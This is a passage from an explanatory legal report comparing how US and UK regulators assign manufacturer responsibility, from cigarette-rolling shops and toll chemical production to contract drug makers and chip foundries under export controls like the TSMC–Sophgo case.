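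TTB did not discuss beer in its ruling, but there are two plausible reasons for the difference. A customer has to work to brew beer but does almost nothing to make cigarettes on a machine, so a rule that he must do the work himself would hardly restrict the cigarette shop. The beer exemption is also limited to 100 gallons a year for a household with one adult and 200 for a larger one, while the tobacco exemption has no limit, so the Treasury could lose far more from it. The lack of a limit is a good reason for Congress to treat the two products differently, but it is weak evidence of what the existing words meant.

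The companies also objected that shops had let customers use slower rolling machines for years without interference. Their lawyer said the new machine made about 20 cigarettes a minute, compared with 800 for the most outdated factory equipment and 20,000 for the most advanced.

### The injunction of 2010

In October 2010 RYO Machine Rental, a maker of the machines, joined a distributor and a retailer called Tightwad Tobacco in suing TTB. The Anti-Injunction Act was an obstacle to the suit because it generally forbids courts to block a tax in advance, so a taxpayer must pay first and then sue for a refund.

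In *RYO Machine Rental, LLC v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, Dowd (2010) dismissed Tightwad's claims because Tightwad could get a permit, pay the tax and ask for it back. The judge let the other two companies continue because they didn't roll cigarettes for anyone, so they had no tax to pay or reclaim. TTB had never called these two companies manufacturers, but they were the only parties left to argue about whether shops were.

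Judge Dowd granted a preliminary injunction in December. An agency must normally invite public comment before it creates a new legal duty, but not before it explains an existing one. The judge found "serious questions" about which of these TTB had done, because it seemed to be reacting to how many cigarettes the new machines could produce, when slower ones had existed for years. He also compared the harms. The two companies were likely to go out of business, and RYO Machine had already furloughed 30 employees. The government claimed to be losing hundreds of millions of dollars, but it hadn't shown that any shop had applied for a permit or that smokers had returned to packaged cigarettes because of TTB's ruling.

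The judge granted the injunction without deciding who made the cigarettes. The *Smokeshop* article overstated the ruling by telling retailers that he had found the companies likely to win. He applied a rule that lets a court grant an injunction on a weaker showing of likely success when the harm to one side is much greater. TTB warned in a newsletter, *RYO Machine Rental, LLC, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2010), that the order did not waive any tax that fell due in the meantime, so shops that kept their machines running risked having to pay it later.

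### A decision in New Hampshire

A state court did reach the merits, under a different law. New Hampshire requires cigarette manufacturers that did not join the 1998 settlement between the big tobacco companies and the states to pay into escrow, in case they later have to cover smokers' health costs. In 2009 the state sued a shop called Tobacco Haven for not paying. The shop's staff avoided touching the machine while a customer was using it, but a lawyer for the state told NH Business Review that "it doesn't matter who pushes the on switch".

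The New Hampshire Supreme Court agreed in *State v. North of the Border Tobacco, LLC* (Lynn, 2011), holding that Tobacco Haven manufactured cigarettes because it had an organised plan to produce them mechanically and profit from them. The court consulted dictionaries, as the federal court in *Broughman* had done for guns. Tobacco Haven's staff told customers which blend would resemble Marlboro Lights, cleared jams and maintained the machines. When a batch came out short, they told the customer to bring it up to 200 with cigarettes the machine had made earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each customer was making his own.

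The court relied on what the staff did as well as on who owned the machine, so a shop that did less might have had a better case. Tobacco Haven's owner had already moved the machines into an enclosure in the convenience store next door, under a new company, where customers brought their own tobacco and paid $5 to use the machines. The justices sent that part of the case back for further proceedings because the parties disputed whether the two companies were working together.

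### Congress changes the definition

Congress addressed the federal question in a highway bill, for which it needed revenue. Under the new text, a person counts as a manufacturer if he supplies consumers, "for commercial purposes", with a machine that can make cigarettes or any other tobacco product. When the Senate first adopted similar wording in March 2012, Mailhot pointed out that it could cover shops that only sold people small rolling machines to take home. House and Senate negotiators added an exception for such sales in June, the trade magazine CStore Decisions reported, and the President signed the bill on July 6.

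The Joint Committee on Taxation expected the change to raise $94 million over ten years, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Hand-rolled cigarettes to help pay for new highway bill*. About fifty shops, each rolling the advertised 50 cartons every day, would owe that much in ten years. The estimate is far less than the hundreds of millions that the government had told Judge Dowd it was losing. One likely explanation is that the committee expected most shops to stop rolling rather than pay the tax.

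Some shops stopped at once. *Tobacco tax tucked into transportation bill* (Gura, 2012) includes an interview with an employee of a shop in Bay City, Michigan, that had unplugged its machines and let four workers go. Phil Accordino, who ran the company that had sued TTB, told Gura, "This is the end of our business."

In August 2012 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit threw out the injunction in *RYO Machine, LLC v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (McKeague, 2012). It held that the case was moot for cigarettes made after the new law, which "definitively settles" the shops' status. For earlier cigarettes, it held that Judge Dowd should not have heard the case, because the companies were trying to protect their customers from a tax in order to protect their own sales. The court compared them to an investment adviser who sues to save a tax shelter he sells.

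The court called TTB's interpretation "plausible on its face", but only to show that this was not one of the rare cases in which the government clearly can't win. CStore Decisions (2012) reported that the judges had upheld the ruling, but no federal court in this litigation decided whether TTB had read the old definition correctly.

A second suit, *Tobacco Outlet Express, LLC v. U.S. Department of Treasury*, challenged the new definition as unconstitutional and failed in December 2012 for the same jurisdictional reason. The companies claimed that no shop could actually qualify as a manufacturer, because the rules required a factory walled off from any retail area and packaging that the machines couldn't produce. Judge Lioi assumed these claims were true and still dismissed the case. If the claims were in fact true, calling the shops manufacturers amounted to banning the service, since Congress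 had given the shops duties that regulators had designed for factories.

TTB began enforcing the law once the injunction was gone. TTB's *Enforcement Efforts in Connection with Cigarette-Making Machines* (2013) reports more than $10,000 of unpaid tax at each of several locations, or about twenty days' trade at the advertised rate. A group of shops under common ownership owed nearly $640,000, and TTB had opened several criminal investigations. Some operators had reorganised as non-profits or "social clubs" that lent machines to members, but TTB held that a club could act for commercial purposes without making a profit. TTB's *Ongoing Enforcement in Connection with Cigarette-Making Machines* (2014) reports that by May 2014 the agency had found every operation it reviewed liable.

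### Selling a machine for home use

A shop that sells a rolling machine for profit is, on an ordinary reading, making it available to consumers for commercial purposes, so without the exception the shop might owe tax on every cigarette the buyer rolled on it. The exception covers a retail sale directly to a consumer for personal home use, provided that nobody uses the machine at a retail premises and that it is designed to make only "personal use quantities". The buyer then makes his own cigarettes, and the old exemption covers him.

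This is close to the position of the company that sells a desktop mill for gun parts, which also loses control of the machine when it sells it. But the tobacco exception depends on how much the machine can produce, while ATF's reasoning about mills does not. The machines in the shops cost between $14,000 and $35,000 and could roll 10,000 cigarettes a day. A dealer who sold one to a household could hardly describe it as designed for personal quantities, and he might then be liable for cigarettes he had no means of counting. TTB's *Cigarette-Making Machines and Other Tobacco Product Machines Made Available for Use* (2012) does not define that phrase, but it makes clear that a company does not become a manufacturer of tobacco products merely by building the machines or distributing them to retailers.

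Under TTB's guidance, a company that rents a machine to consumers, rather than selling it, generally still owes the tax, whether or not the machine is on a retail premises. The rental company can therefore be the manufacturer even when a smoker keeps the machine at home and controls it in practice. The new definition goes further than the control-of-equipment test in TTB's ruling, since supplying the machine commercially is enough.

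### What the new definition settled

Under the old definition, TTB had to argue that the customer wasn't producing the cigarettes, because otherwise the exemption for personal use seemed to apply. Congress made that argument unnecessary by extending the definition to shops that make machines available for the consumer's own personal consumption. The shop is now the manufacturer whether or not loading the hopper and pressing the button counts as making the cigarettes.

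Congress also closed a gap that TTB had left. Tobacco tax law refers to the "removal" of products from a factory, but in these shops the customer carried the cigarettes out. The amendment treats the person who provided the machine as the one who removed them. ATF had faced a similar problem when it had to describe handing a customer his own gun part as "distribution", but it could rely only on its own interpretation.

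The amendment also ended the complaint about public comment, because Congress doesn't have to invite any. An operator couldn't escape the new definition by putting the tobacco and the machine in separate companies, as Tobacco Haven's owner had tried to do, because the company with the machine would be the manufacturer regardless of who sold the tobacco. But Congress changed only the tax definition. Mailhot noted that the Food and Drug Administration regulates tobacco manufacturers under a separate one, which the amendment did not directly affect, so a shop could in principle be a manufacturer for tax purposes but not under the FDA's rules.

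### A machine that does one thing

Accordino compared his machines to the coffee grinders in grocery stores. The comparison has some appeal, because nobody calls a grocer a coffee manufacturer when a shopper grinds a bag of beans. It also shows a problem with the words Congress chose, which, read literally, require the grocer to get a permit. The permit requirement covers providing consumers with a machine "capable of making" a tobacco product. Snuff is a tobacco product, which the tax code defines as finely cut, ground or powdered tobacco that isn't intended for smoking, and a coffee grinder can presumably grind tobacco.

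No sensible official would read the definition that way, but the example shows how much the definition depends on the kind of machine Congress had in mind. A cigarette-rolling machine does only one thing, so the shop knows in advance what every customer will make and can work out the tax by counting cartons, without inspecting orders or guessing at intentions. TTB's claim that the machine makes the cigarettes is also more convincing here, because the machine's builder settled nearly everything about the product and left the customer to choose little beyond the blend.

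A milling machine can cut a gun receiver, a bicycle part or a door hinge. If Congress extended the definition of a gun manufacturer to anyone who provides a machine capable of making a receiver, it would cover school workshops and hobby clubs where no one had ever made one. ATF's test avoids this by applying to businesses that machine receivers or let customers do so. California avoided it by restricting only mills whose sole or primary function is making firearms.

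A single purpose was not enough to make the provider a manufacturer, however, because a small rolling machine for home use has the same purpose and Congress did not count its seller as a manufacturer. The single purpose did remove any need to ask what the provider knew, so the tobacco shops never had to check what a customer was making. The owner of a general-purpose machine may not know what a customer is making unless he looks at the job, so a rule that makes him responsible for the product also obliges him to look.

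## Drugs and chemicals made under contract

In contract manufacturing, one firm owns a product and decides what it should be, and another supplies the plant and the workers. Unlike a cigarette-rolling machine, a drug or chemical plant can make many products, and the firm that orders one often knows more about it than the firm that runs the plant. ATF and TTB named only the shop as the maker of cigarettes rolled on its machine, but US regulators of drugs and chemicals often name both firms.

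They can do so partly because the customers are different. A smoker who spent eight minutes at a rolling machine couldn't have kept production records or inspected the shop. A company that orders tons of a chemical has staff, a written contract and usually some way to check on the plant, so it can carry out a manufacturer's duties.

### When the customer is also a manufacturer

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it manufactures a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. EPA has 90 days to review the notice. The agency had to decide which company should file the notice when one firm hires another to make a new chemical.

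eCFR's *Premanufacture Notification*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the current answer. The firm that runs the plant is always a manufacturer. Its customer is "also a manufacturer" if the plant makes the substance exclusively for that customer, and if the customer specifies the substance, controls the total amount produced and controls "the basic technology for the plant process". This is the specification test, and a customer must meet every part of it. An ordinary buyer who orders a drum of solvent from a catalogue does not, because he has no say in how the supplier makes solvent or how much it makes.

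EPA's *TSCA Chemical Data Reporting Fact Sheet* (2016) applies the same conditions to a different duty, the periodic reporting of chemicals made in large volumes. In one of its invented examples, ABC Company hires MegaToll to make 30,000 pounds of Chemical K in 2013 and again in 2015. As a toll manufacturer, MegaToll provides the site, staff and equipment, while ABC decides on the substance, the amount and the basic process. Both companies are therefore manufacturers of Chemical K. This would be true even if MegaToll made other chemicals for other people, because the exclusivity condition applies to the substance, not the plant.

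Now suppose ABC still names the chemical, sets the quantity and is the only customer, but MegaToll uses its own process, which ABC neither chose nor can change. ABC fails only the condition about controlling the process, but that makes it just a buyer, and MegaToll alone is the manufacturer.

In EPA's example, TopChem makes Chemical D for four companies in the same year, in amounts from 1,000 to 60,000 pounds. Because TopChem does not make the chemical exclusively for any one of them, none of the four is a manufacturer, whatever their contracts say about the process, and only TopChem must report. This is sensible in that only TopChem knows the total. But the company that ordered 60,000 pounds might have designed the chemical and dictated how to make it, and even the smallest order from another company would keep it from counting as a manufacturer. It might never learn of that order, which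 could even come in a different year because EPA looks at the whole four-year reporting period.

The specification test also gives an odd result for the automated workshop described at the beginning. Customer C named the part it wanted and was the only person to receive it, but the AI model chose the cuts. If firearms law used this test, C would not be a maker, but an expert customer who sent the workshop a complete cutting programme probably would be. A test based on the customer's control of the process therefore covers fewer customers as tools determine more of the process.

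### Who files the paperwork

For a new chemical, EPA requires the customer to notify it, instead of the toll manufacturer, if the customer meets the test. For periodic reports, both companies count as manufacturers, and EPA requires one report for each chemical at each site but lets them arrange who files it. eCFR's *Duplicative reporting* gives them two options. The customer can start the report and notify the toll manufacturer, which fills in the rest, or the two can agree in writing that the toll manufacturer will complete the whole report with information from the customer. If neither reports, both are liable.

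The different rules probably reflect what each firm knows. A notice about a new chemical mainly covers the chemical's identity and intended use, which the customer can describe. A periodic report also covers details such as how many workers may have been exposed, which probably only the plant knows. In the ABC example, ABC would have to ask MegaToll for those figures even if it had agreed to prepare the report.

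A customer and the plant it hires may want to keep secrets from each other. EPA's *Determining the Chemical Substances Subject to the CDR Rule* explains that when the customer starts the report, each firm submits its own part and cannot see the other's. EPA also says that the customer is still responsible if the plant promises to report and then fails to. The promise therefore gives the customer at most a claim against the plant.

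The two firms are not always jointly responsible. If one of them qualifies for EPA's exemption for small manufacturers, only the larger firm is liable for a missing report. If the plant is in Canada, EPA does not treat it as a manufacturer, and the US customer must report as the importer. The definition of a manufacturer also varies within the same body of rules. eCFR's *Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, which covers EPA's demands for information about particular chemicals, defines a manufacturer without mentioning customers. A firm can therefore count as a chemical's maker when it notifies EPA of the chemical, but only as a buyer when EPA later asks manufacturers for information under those rules.

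### Two firms responsible for one drug

FDA "regards extramural facilities as an extension of the manufacturer's own facility", according to eCFR's *Contract facilities (including consulting laboratories) utilized as extramural facilities by pharmaceutical manufacturers*. The manufacturer here is the firm whose drug it is, and the extramural facility might be an outside packager, a testing laboratory or a plant that grinds the ingredients. If the outside plant is dirty, the owner of the drug is in the same position as if its own factory were dirty, no matter how closely it directed the plant.

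FDA also requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject its drugs. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* extends that unit's responsibility to drugs that another company makes, packs or stores under contract. A drug's owner must therefore decide whether each batch is fit to sell, even if the owner has no factory.

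FDA holds that the contractor has duties of its own, though the word "extension" might suggest otherwise. *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (FDA, 2016) makes each firm responsible for following good manufacturing practice in the work it performs. A drug counts as adulterated if anyone in the chain made it in breach of those rules, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets themselves.

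Congress strengthened the case against the owner in 2012, when it specified that good manufacturing practice includes overseeing and controlling production. An owner that supervises a contractor is therefore doing part of what the law regulates. ATF looked for a gun's maker where the milling was done, but FDA also treats reviewing a drug's test results and approving its release as part of making it.

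Under the FDA guidance, supermarkets and pharmacies that buy finished medicines and sell them as a store brand are not owners. According to FDA's guidance on inspections, the definition of a manufacturer for biological products such as vaccines includes a company that applies for the product licence and takes responsibility for meeting the standards, whether or not it owns the plant.

### What a contract can divide

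FDA recommends that the drug's owner and the contract plant sign a quality agreement, which lists the tasks involved in making the drug and names who will do each one. It can cover who maintains the equipment, approves suppliers, tests samples and investigates failed results, and which changes the plant may make without the owner's consent. FDA advises keeping the quality agreement separate from the commercial contract that covers prices and limits on damages. FDA inspectors may ask to read the quality agreement.

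The agreement cannot transfer the legal duty to follow good manufacturing practice. The plant must approve or reject the results of its own work, and the owner must decide on the final release. Neither firm can therefore use the table of who does what as a defence if the work goes undone. Anyone who proposes a similar table for AI systems would need to decide whether it should divide only the work or the liability as well.

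FDA illustrates the rule with hypothetical cases based on problems its investigators often find. In one, the agreement makes the drug's owner responsible for maintaining the plant's equipment. The owner neglects it, and the plant keeps making an injectable drug with leaking seals and tarnished pipes. FDA would find the plant in violation for knowingly using defective equipment, and could find the owner in violation for failing to oversee the plant.

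In another case, a plant's staff see that the ingredients of a powder are separating and conclude that only a new process and different components will solve the problem. The agreement requires the owner's consent to such a change, and the owner refuses. The plant breaks the rules by continuing with the flawed process. FDA does not say what the plant should have done, but the only lawful course left was apparently to stop making the drug. Under these rules, a contractor must sometimes refuse a customer's order, which an ordinary supplier rarely has to do.

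### Letters to a contractor and an owner

In 2026, FDA applied these principles to both sides of the industry through warning letters, in which it describes violations it believes it has found and asks for corrections. The letters are not court judgments, and the firms may dispute them.

FDA's *Medical Products Laboratories, Inc* (2026) is an April 9 letter to a Philadelphia company that makes drugs for itself or others to sell. The company began a study to show that its process for one product gave consistent results, abandoned it "at the direction of your customer", and kept making batches for sale. Also on a customer's instruction, it labelled a product for storage across a wider range of temperatures than its tests supported. FDA also objected to how the company had handled microbial contamination, including one batch that failed a test, which the company sampled again and then released.

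The company and its customer had a quality agreement for one of the products, but FDA told the company that it was responsible for the quality of its drugs "regardless of agreements in place with product owners". The company replied that it could "no longer rely on written justifications from product owners" to depart from the general rules, which suggests that it had thought a customer's letter was enough.

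On August 7, FDA turned to a customer of contract manufacturers in *Safrel Pharmaceuticals LLC* (2026). Safrel, a New Jersey company, stores, labels, releases and distributes over-the-counter medicines under its own label. It told inspectors that it did not oversee its suppliers and contract manufacturers. It had no written division of duties with them and did not ask for certificates showing the test results for the drugs it received. FDA had found one of those contractors in breach of the rules at several inspections.

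FDA told Safrel, in almost the same words it had used in April, that Safrel was responsible for its drugs regardless of its agreements with contract facilities. Safrel had no agreement with those facilities dividing responsibility for quality.

### Responsibility without knowledge

A firm in Safrel's position cannot defend itself against the lesser criminal offences in drug law by saying that it did not know what its contractor was doing. Subject to Inquiry (2025), a legal blog, explains that selling an adulterated drug across state lines is a misdemeanour even if the seller did not know of the defect and meant no harm, and a felony if the seller intended to defraud or mislead.

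In the leading case, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), Buffalo Pharmacal had bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label, and some turned out to be adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree on whether to convict the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, although there was no evidence that he had known about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority accepted that this was hard on him but thought Congress had preferred to burden people who could at least find out about the danger rather than the public, which could not protect itself.

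*Dotterweich* extends the reasoning in *Balint*, where the Court expected a dealer to find out what he was selling. Dotterweich ran a dealer's business but was not the dealer himself. The Court asked whether he had a responsible share in the forbidden transaction, and left juries to decide how large that share had to be.

The Court returned to the question in *United States v. Park* (Burger, 1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses, according to the opinion in Open Textbooks' *White-Collar Crimes* (2016). The same Act covers food, and inspectors had found rodents in a warehouse where Acme kept it. FDA had written to Park about the conditions, and he said he had relied on a subordinate to deal with them.

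The Court reinstated Park's conviction. Hogan Lovells' *White House issues executive order limiting criminal enforcement of regulatory offenses* explains that the company's by-laws gave him final responsibility for sanitation, so delegating the work did not excuse him. The government had to prove that an officer had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and did not do so. An officer could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

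The rule therefore does not require that the officer knew of the violation, only that he had the power to prevent or correct it. It resembles the control-of-equipment test, except that the relevant control is over a business instead of a machine. Park concerned a subordinate, not an outside contractor, but a drug company officer would have difficulty relying on that difference when FDA treats the contractor's plant as part of the company's own.

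Prosecutors are now less likely to use the rule. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that discourages criminal cases against people who did not know they were breaking a regulation. The order did not change the underlying law, but the Justice Department also planned to disband the branch that had brought many of these cases, according to the law firm Sidley (2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent, counted 26 criminal regulatory offences across its agencies in a review that the order required. HHS describes clear rules as a way to focus enforcement on serious or intentional wrongdoing. The warning letters of 2026 show that FDA still holds firms responsible without asking what they knew. It can also seek to seize the drugs or obtain an injunction, neither of which requires proof of a guilty mind.

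### Each relying on the other

Making two firms responsible may leave a drug less safe if each assumes the other is checking it. In real cases, Medical Products Laboratories treated its customers' instructions as a reason to skip tests, and Safrel left quality to its contractors. In another of FDA's invented cases, a testing laboratory keeps getting inconsistent results but does not correct the method because the owner specified it.

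Written agreements help prevent tasks from going undone because nobody was told to do them, but they can also create gaps. *Warning Letter*, a trade-press report, describes how FDA objected to a drug company's agreement that left the decision to approve or reject its products entirely to the contractor. The company had also sent an auditor to the contractor but had no record of the auditor's conclusions.

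Inspection is the stronger answer because it doesn't depend on what the firms tell each other. FDA's *Jabil Inc* (2026), an August 27 letter about a Maryland plant that fills sterile injections for other companies, shows the value of a visit. The production record for one batch listed 12 interventions, times when an operator had to step in during filling and might have contaminated the drug. An owner who relied only on that record would have had little reason to worry, but other records pointed to about 200 interventions.

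Inspections do not always come in time, though. When FDA's investigators visited the Maryland plant in February and March 2026, findings of fungi in its filling suites and nearby cleanrooms had been rising since 2023. Owners can inspect more often than FDA, and a good quality agreement lets them audit the plant and requires the plant to tell them what inspectors found. FDA also reserves the right to tell an owner directly about problems at its contractor. But the right to audit does little for an owner that neglects to use it, like the one in an FDA hypothetical example that has never audited its laboratory, although its own rule requires an audit every two years.

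Holding only one firm responsible would not obviously work better. If only the plant were responsible, an owner could press it to skip a study without legal risk from the result. If only the owner were responsible, the plant with leaking seals could keep working until somebody told it to stop. FDA writes to firms whose checks have failed, so the published letters cannot show how often a second firm's check catches a problem. They do show that each firm can cause a failure that the other could prevent.

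Mutual reliance matters less for chemical reports than for drug production, because a firm can confirm in one message that it filed a report but cannot confirm the quality of a year's drug production that way. EPA suggests that the firm that files the report confirm this to the other. Since both are liable if the report is missing, each has a reason to ask.

### Medicines made beside the patient

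Some treatments last only seconds or minutes once made, so a plant cannot ship them. Hospitals have to make them on site, perhaps at hundreds of locations, using equipment and methods that another company designed. The company controls the process, but the hospital controls the room and its staff may run the machine, so it can be unclear which of them is the maker. The same question arises when a patient operates the device at home.

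Since July 23, 2025, *The Human Medicines (Amendment) (Modular Manufacture and Point of Care) Regulations 2025* has covered medicines in the United Kingdom that can only be made at or near the place of use, and medicines made in relocatable factory units. In each case, one company must hold a manufacturer's licence and run a control site, from which it supervises production at the remote sites. It must ensure that each remote site follows good manufacturing practice and makes only the products on the company's licence.

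The licence lists only the control site, according to the *Decentralised manufacture hub*, a government guidance page. The licence holder keeps a master file for each product that describes the process and lists the production sites. The licence holder approves new sites itself and reports changes to the regulator, the MHRA, every year. The MHRA can suspend one site without closing the others, and the licence holder must apply for permission to reopen it.

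Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can ordinarily prepare some medicines without a manufacturer's licence. *Human medicines Modular Manufacture and Point of Care regulations 2025* (2025), the government's overview, explains that those exemptions do not cover products under the new scheme. Otherwise, a company could have supplied the machine and argued that hospital staff were only preparing a medicine for their patient, much as the tobacco shops argued that smokers were rolling their own cigarettes.

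ATF treated a shop as the maker because the shop already controlled the mill, whereas the MHRA requires a company to establish control before anyone may produce the medicine. Under *Decentralised manufacture*, the UK guideline on manufacturing practice, the control site should provide the equipment, oversee its maintenance and calibration, train the remote staff and tell every site whether it may operate. The company also needs technical agreements with the hospitals that host its equipment, because it cannot simply give orders to their employees.

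The scheme makes clear who must answer to the regulator, but the licence holder still has to rely on people it does not employ. The control site has no time to examine a medicine that expires within minutes. Instead, someone at the hospital who did not make the product checks the available records and releases it. The company's qualified person, who certifies batches, reviews the full file after the patient has been treated, so that review can protect only later patients. MHRA inspectors visit the control site and only a representative selection of the others, so they also depend on the company to find problems at the rest.

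The MHRA's *Decentralised Manufacturing* (2025) states that central production remains the default and that a company must justify a departure by its benefit to patients, not by cost alone. The EU has drafted similar legislation, and the FDA has its own initiative. The British rules are too new to show how regulators will divide blame when hospital staff ignore the master file. The licence holder must ensure that staff follow it, but the ban on making such a product outside the file applies to any "person", so the hospital might also be in breach.

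The company's control must extend furthest when the medicine is made at home. Under the guideline, the company should train the person who will operate the device, assess whether they can use it correctly, and monitor the equipment remotely where possible. In the United States, by contrast, the seller of a desktop mill has no further duties regarding what the buyer makes with it. A company that sold a medicine-making device and kept no connection to it could not meet the conditions of the British licence, and unless another company took on the role, nobody could lawfully use the device to make the medicine.

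## Chips made by a foundry for another company's design

Many companies that design advanced computer chips have no factory. They send a finished layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and another firm may package the result. Contract drug manufacturing divides design and production in the same way, but the US chip rules discussed here regulate sending chips to certain places and customers, not making them. The duty therefore falls on whoever ships the chip, which is often the foundry.

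A foundry builds circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, which is then cut into small rectangles called dies. The packaging firm mounts one or more dies in a housing, sometimes adding high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use, and tests the finished part. So a foundry can make a die without knowing how powerful the final product will be.

The designer specifies the circuit down to its smallest features, but the foundry controls the production process. Under the specification test that EPA applies to chemicals, the designer would therefore usually not count as a manufacturer, and the foundry would be the only one.

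### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

A country's export law ordinarily covers goods that leave its territory. The US foreign direct product rule also covers some goods made abroad. It applies if the item, the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant is the direct product of certain US technology or software. If a foundry in Taiwan makes a chip on machines developed with American technology, the chip can fall under US export law even if it has never been in the United States.

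BIS, the export licensing agency, counts only people in the United States as exporters, so the rules impose matching duties on people who ship controlled goods between foreign countries. The American company whose technology went into the machines does not become the exporter of the chips, just as the seller of a desktop mill is not the maker of the buyer's gun. The origin of the machines determines whether US law applies, but the foundry that uses them has the duty.

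The US government used this power against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. It put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, and in 2020 cut the company off from chips made with US technology or software. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest foundry, then stopped taking new orders from Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to chips above a set performance level bound for China, whoever the customer was. BIS believed such chips were extremely hard to make without American technology, software or tools, so the rule reached nearly every foundry able to produce them.

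### The Sophgo order

In October 2024 it emerged that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor contained a part made by TSMC. The part matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TechSpot, citing Reuters and its two unnamed sources, reported that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to that design. He thought most had probably reached Huawei.

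All three companies denied breaking US rules, PWS reported. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reported that TSMC said in October 2024 it was in contact with the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, and knew of no investigation into itself. By April 2025, Reuters's sources said the department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo.

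TSMC could argue that it shipped to Sophgo, not Huawei. That would help if it were accused of supplying a blacklisted company. It would help less if the chip exceeded the performance limit, because TSMC would then have needed a licence to send it to any customer in China. An honest mistake is not a complete defence either, since BIS penalised the exporter that made the data-entry error.

Reuters's sources said the penalty could be $1 billion or more. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine at that maximum would mean the chips were worth $500 million. If the order was for three million chips, that is about $167 each, a believable price for an advanced die.

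In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable. But no fine or settlement appears to have become public by late 2026, so it is unclear what the government thinks TSMC should have done.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that TSMC should have been alarmed when a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware ordered a part with tens of billions of transistors, which is difficult and expensive to develop. The argument is fair, but it is easier to make now that the part has been found inside a Huawei processor. A foundry serves many unfamiliar companies with ambitious designs, and most of those companies are presumably what they claim to be.

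### Why the designer's word was not enough

To help foundries spot such orders, BIS told them in October 2023 to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer said about its performance. A foundry that saw this warning sign had to investigate and, if it couldn't resolve its doubts, ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule, explains why this failed. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another firm package it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might have a contract forbidding it to analyse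 the design file, and working out a chip's performance from that file is hard anyway.

BIS had concluded that a foundry, unlike the druggist in *Balint*, often couldn't find out what it was selling. BIS therefore based the rule on facts a foundry can establish, such as the generation of the manufacturing process and the approximate number of transistors.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

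The January 2025 rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if they are made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process or have transistors that are not flat. When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes the chip is a restricted one designed or marketed for data centres. Unless the firm overcomes that presumption, it must follow all the rules for restricted chips. As BIS wrote the rule, that meant needing a licence for any destination.

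One way to overcome the presumption depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. It also recognised "authorized" designers, which it had not vetted individually. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, and must not be located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The designer must still state that the chip's performance is below the limit, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025). BIS accepts this statement because it trusts the designer.

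For other designers, the foundry can overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attesting that the finished part has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the part has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An outside packaging firm can give the same attestation if it is one of the 24 packagers BIS has approved.

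BIS calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 18 billion transistors and a package with two of them as 36 billion. The foundry knows the die area and the process density without reading the design. The drawback is that a sparsely filled die counts the same as a densely packed one of the same size.

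### What a foundry must report

The foundry must report to BIS every three months on each authorized designer whose restricted or presumed-restricted chips it makes, giving the designer's name, address and contact, the products and the number sold. It also submits a vetting form with questions about whether the company is genuine, whether it appears on a government screening list, and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a warning sign, and it must investigate before going ahead.

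Once a customer joins the approved list, the foundry no longer has to file these reports for that customer, but it must keep checking the customer and its chips. BIS can suspend or remove an approved company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorized status to be mostly temporary. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer has authorized status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers.

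### One order under both systems

Suppose S, a small designer in Singapore, asks foundry F to make a chip that S says is for security cameras. S is not on the approved list, and Singapore isn't one of the places whose designers qualify as authorized. The die counts as having 18 billion transistors, and S wants F to send it unpackaged to a firm in Malaysia that BIS has not approved.

Before 2025, the order would not have triggered the warning about 50 billion transistors, so F could have accepted S's description and shipped the dies unless it had some other reason for suspicion. If S was lying and the Malaysian firm was joining several dies into an AI processor, the government would have had to discover this itself, perhaps by finding one of the processors and tracing its dies back to F.

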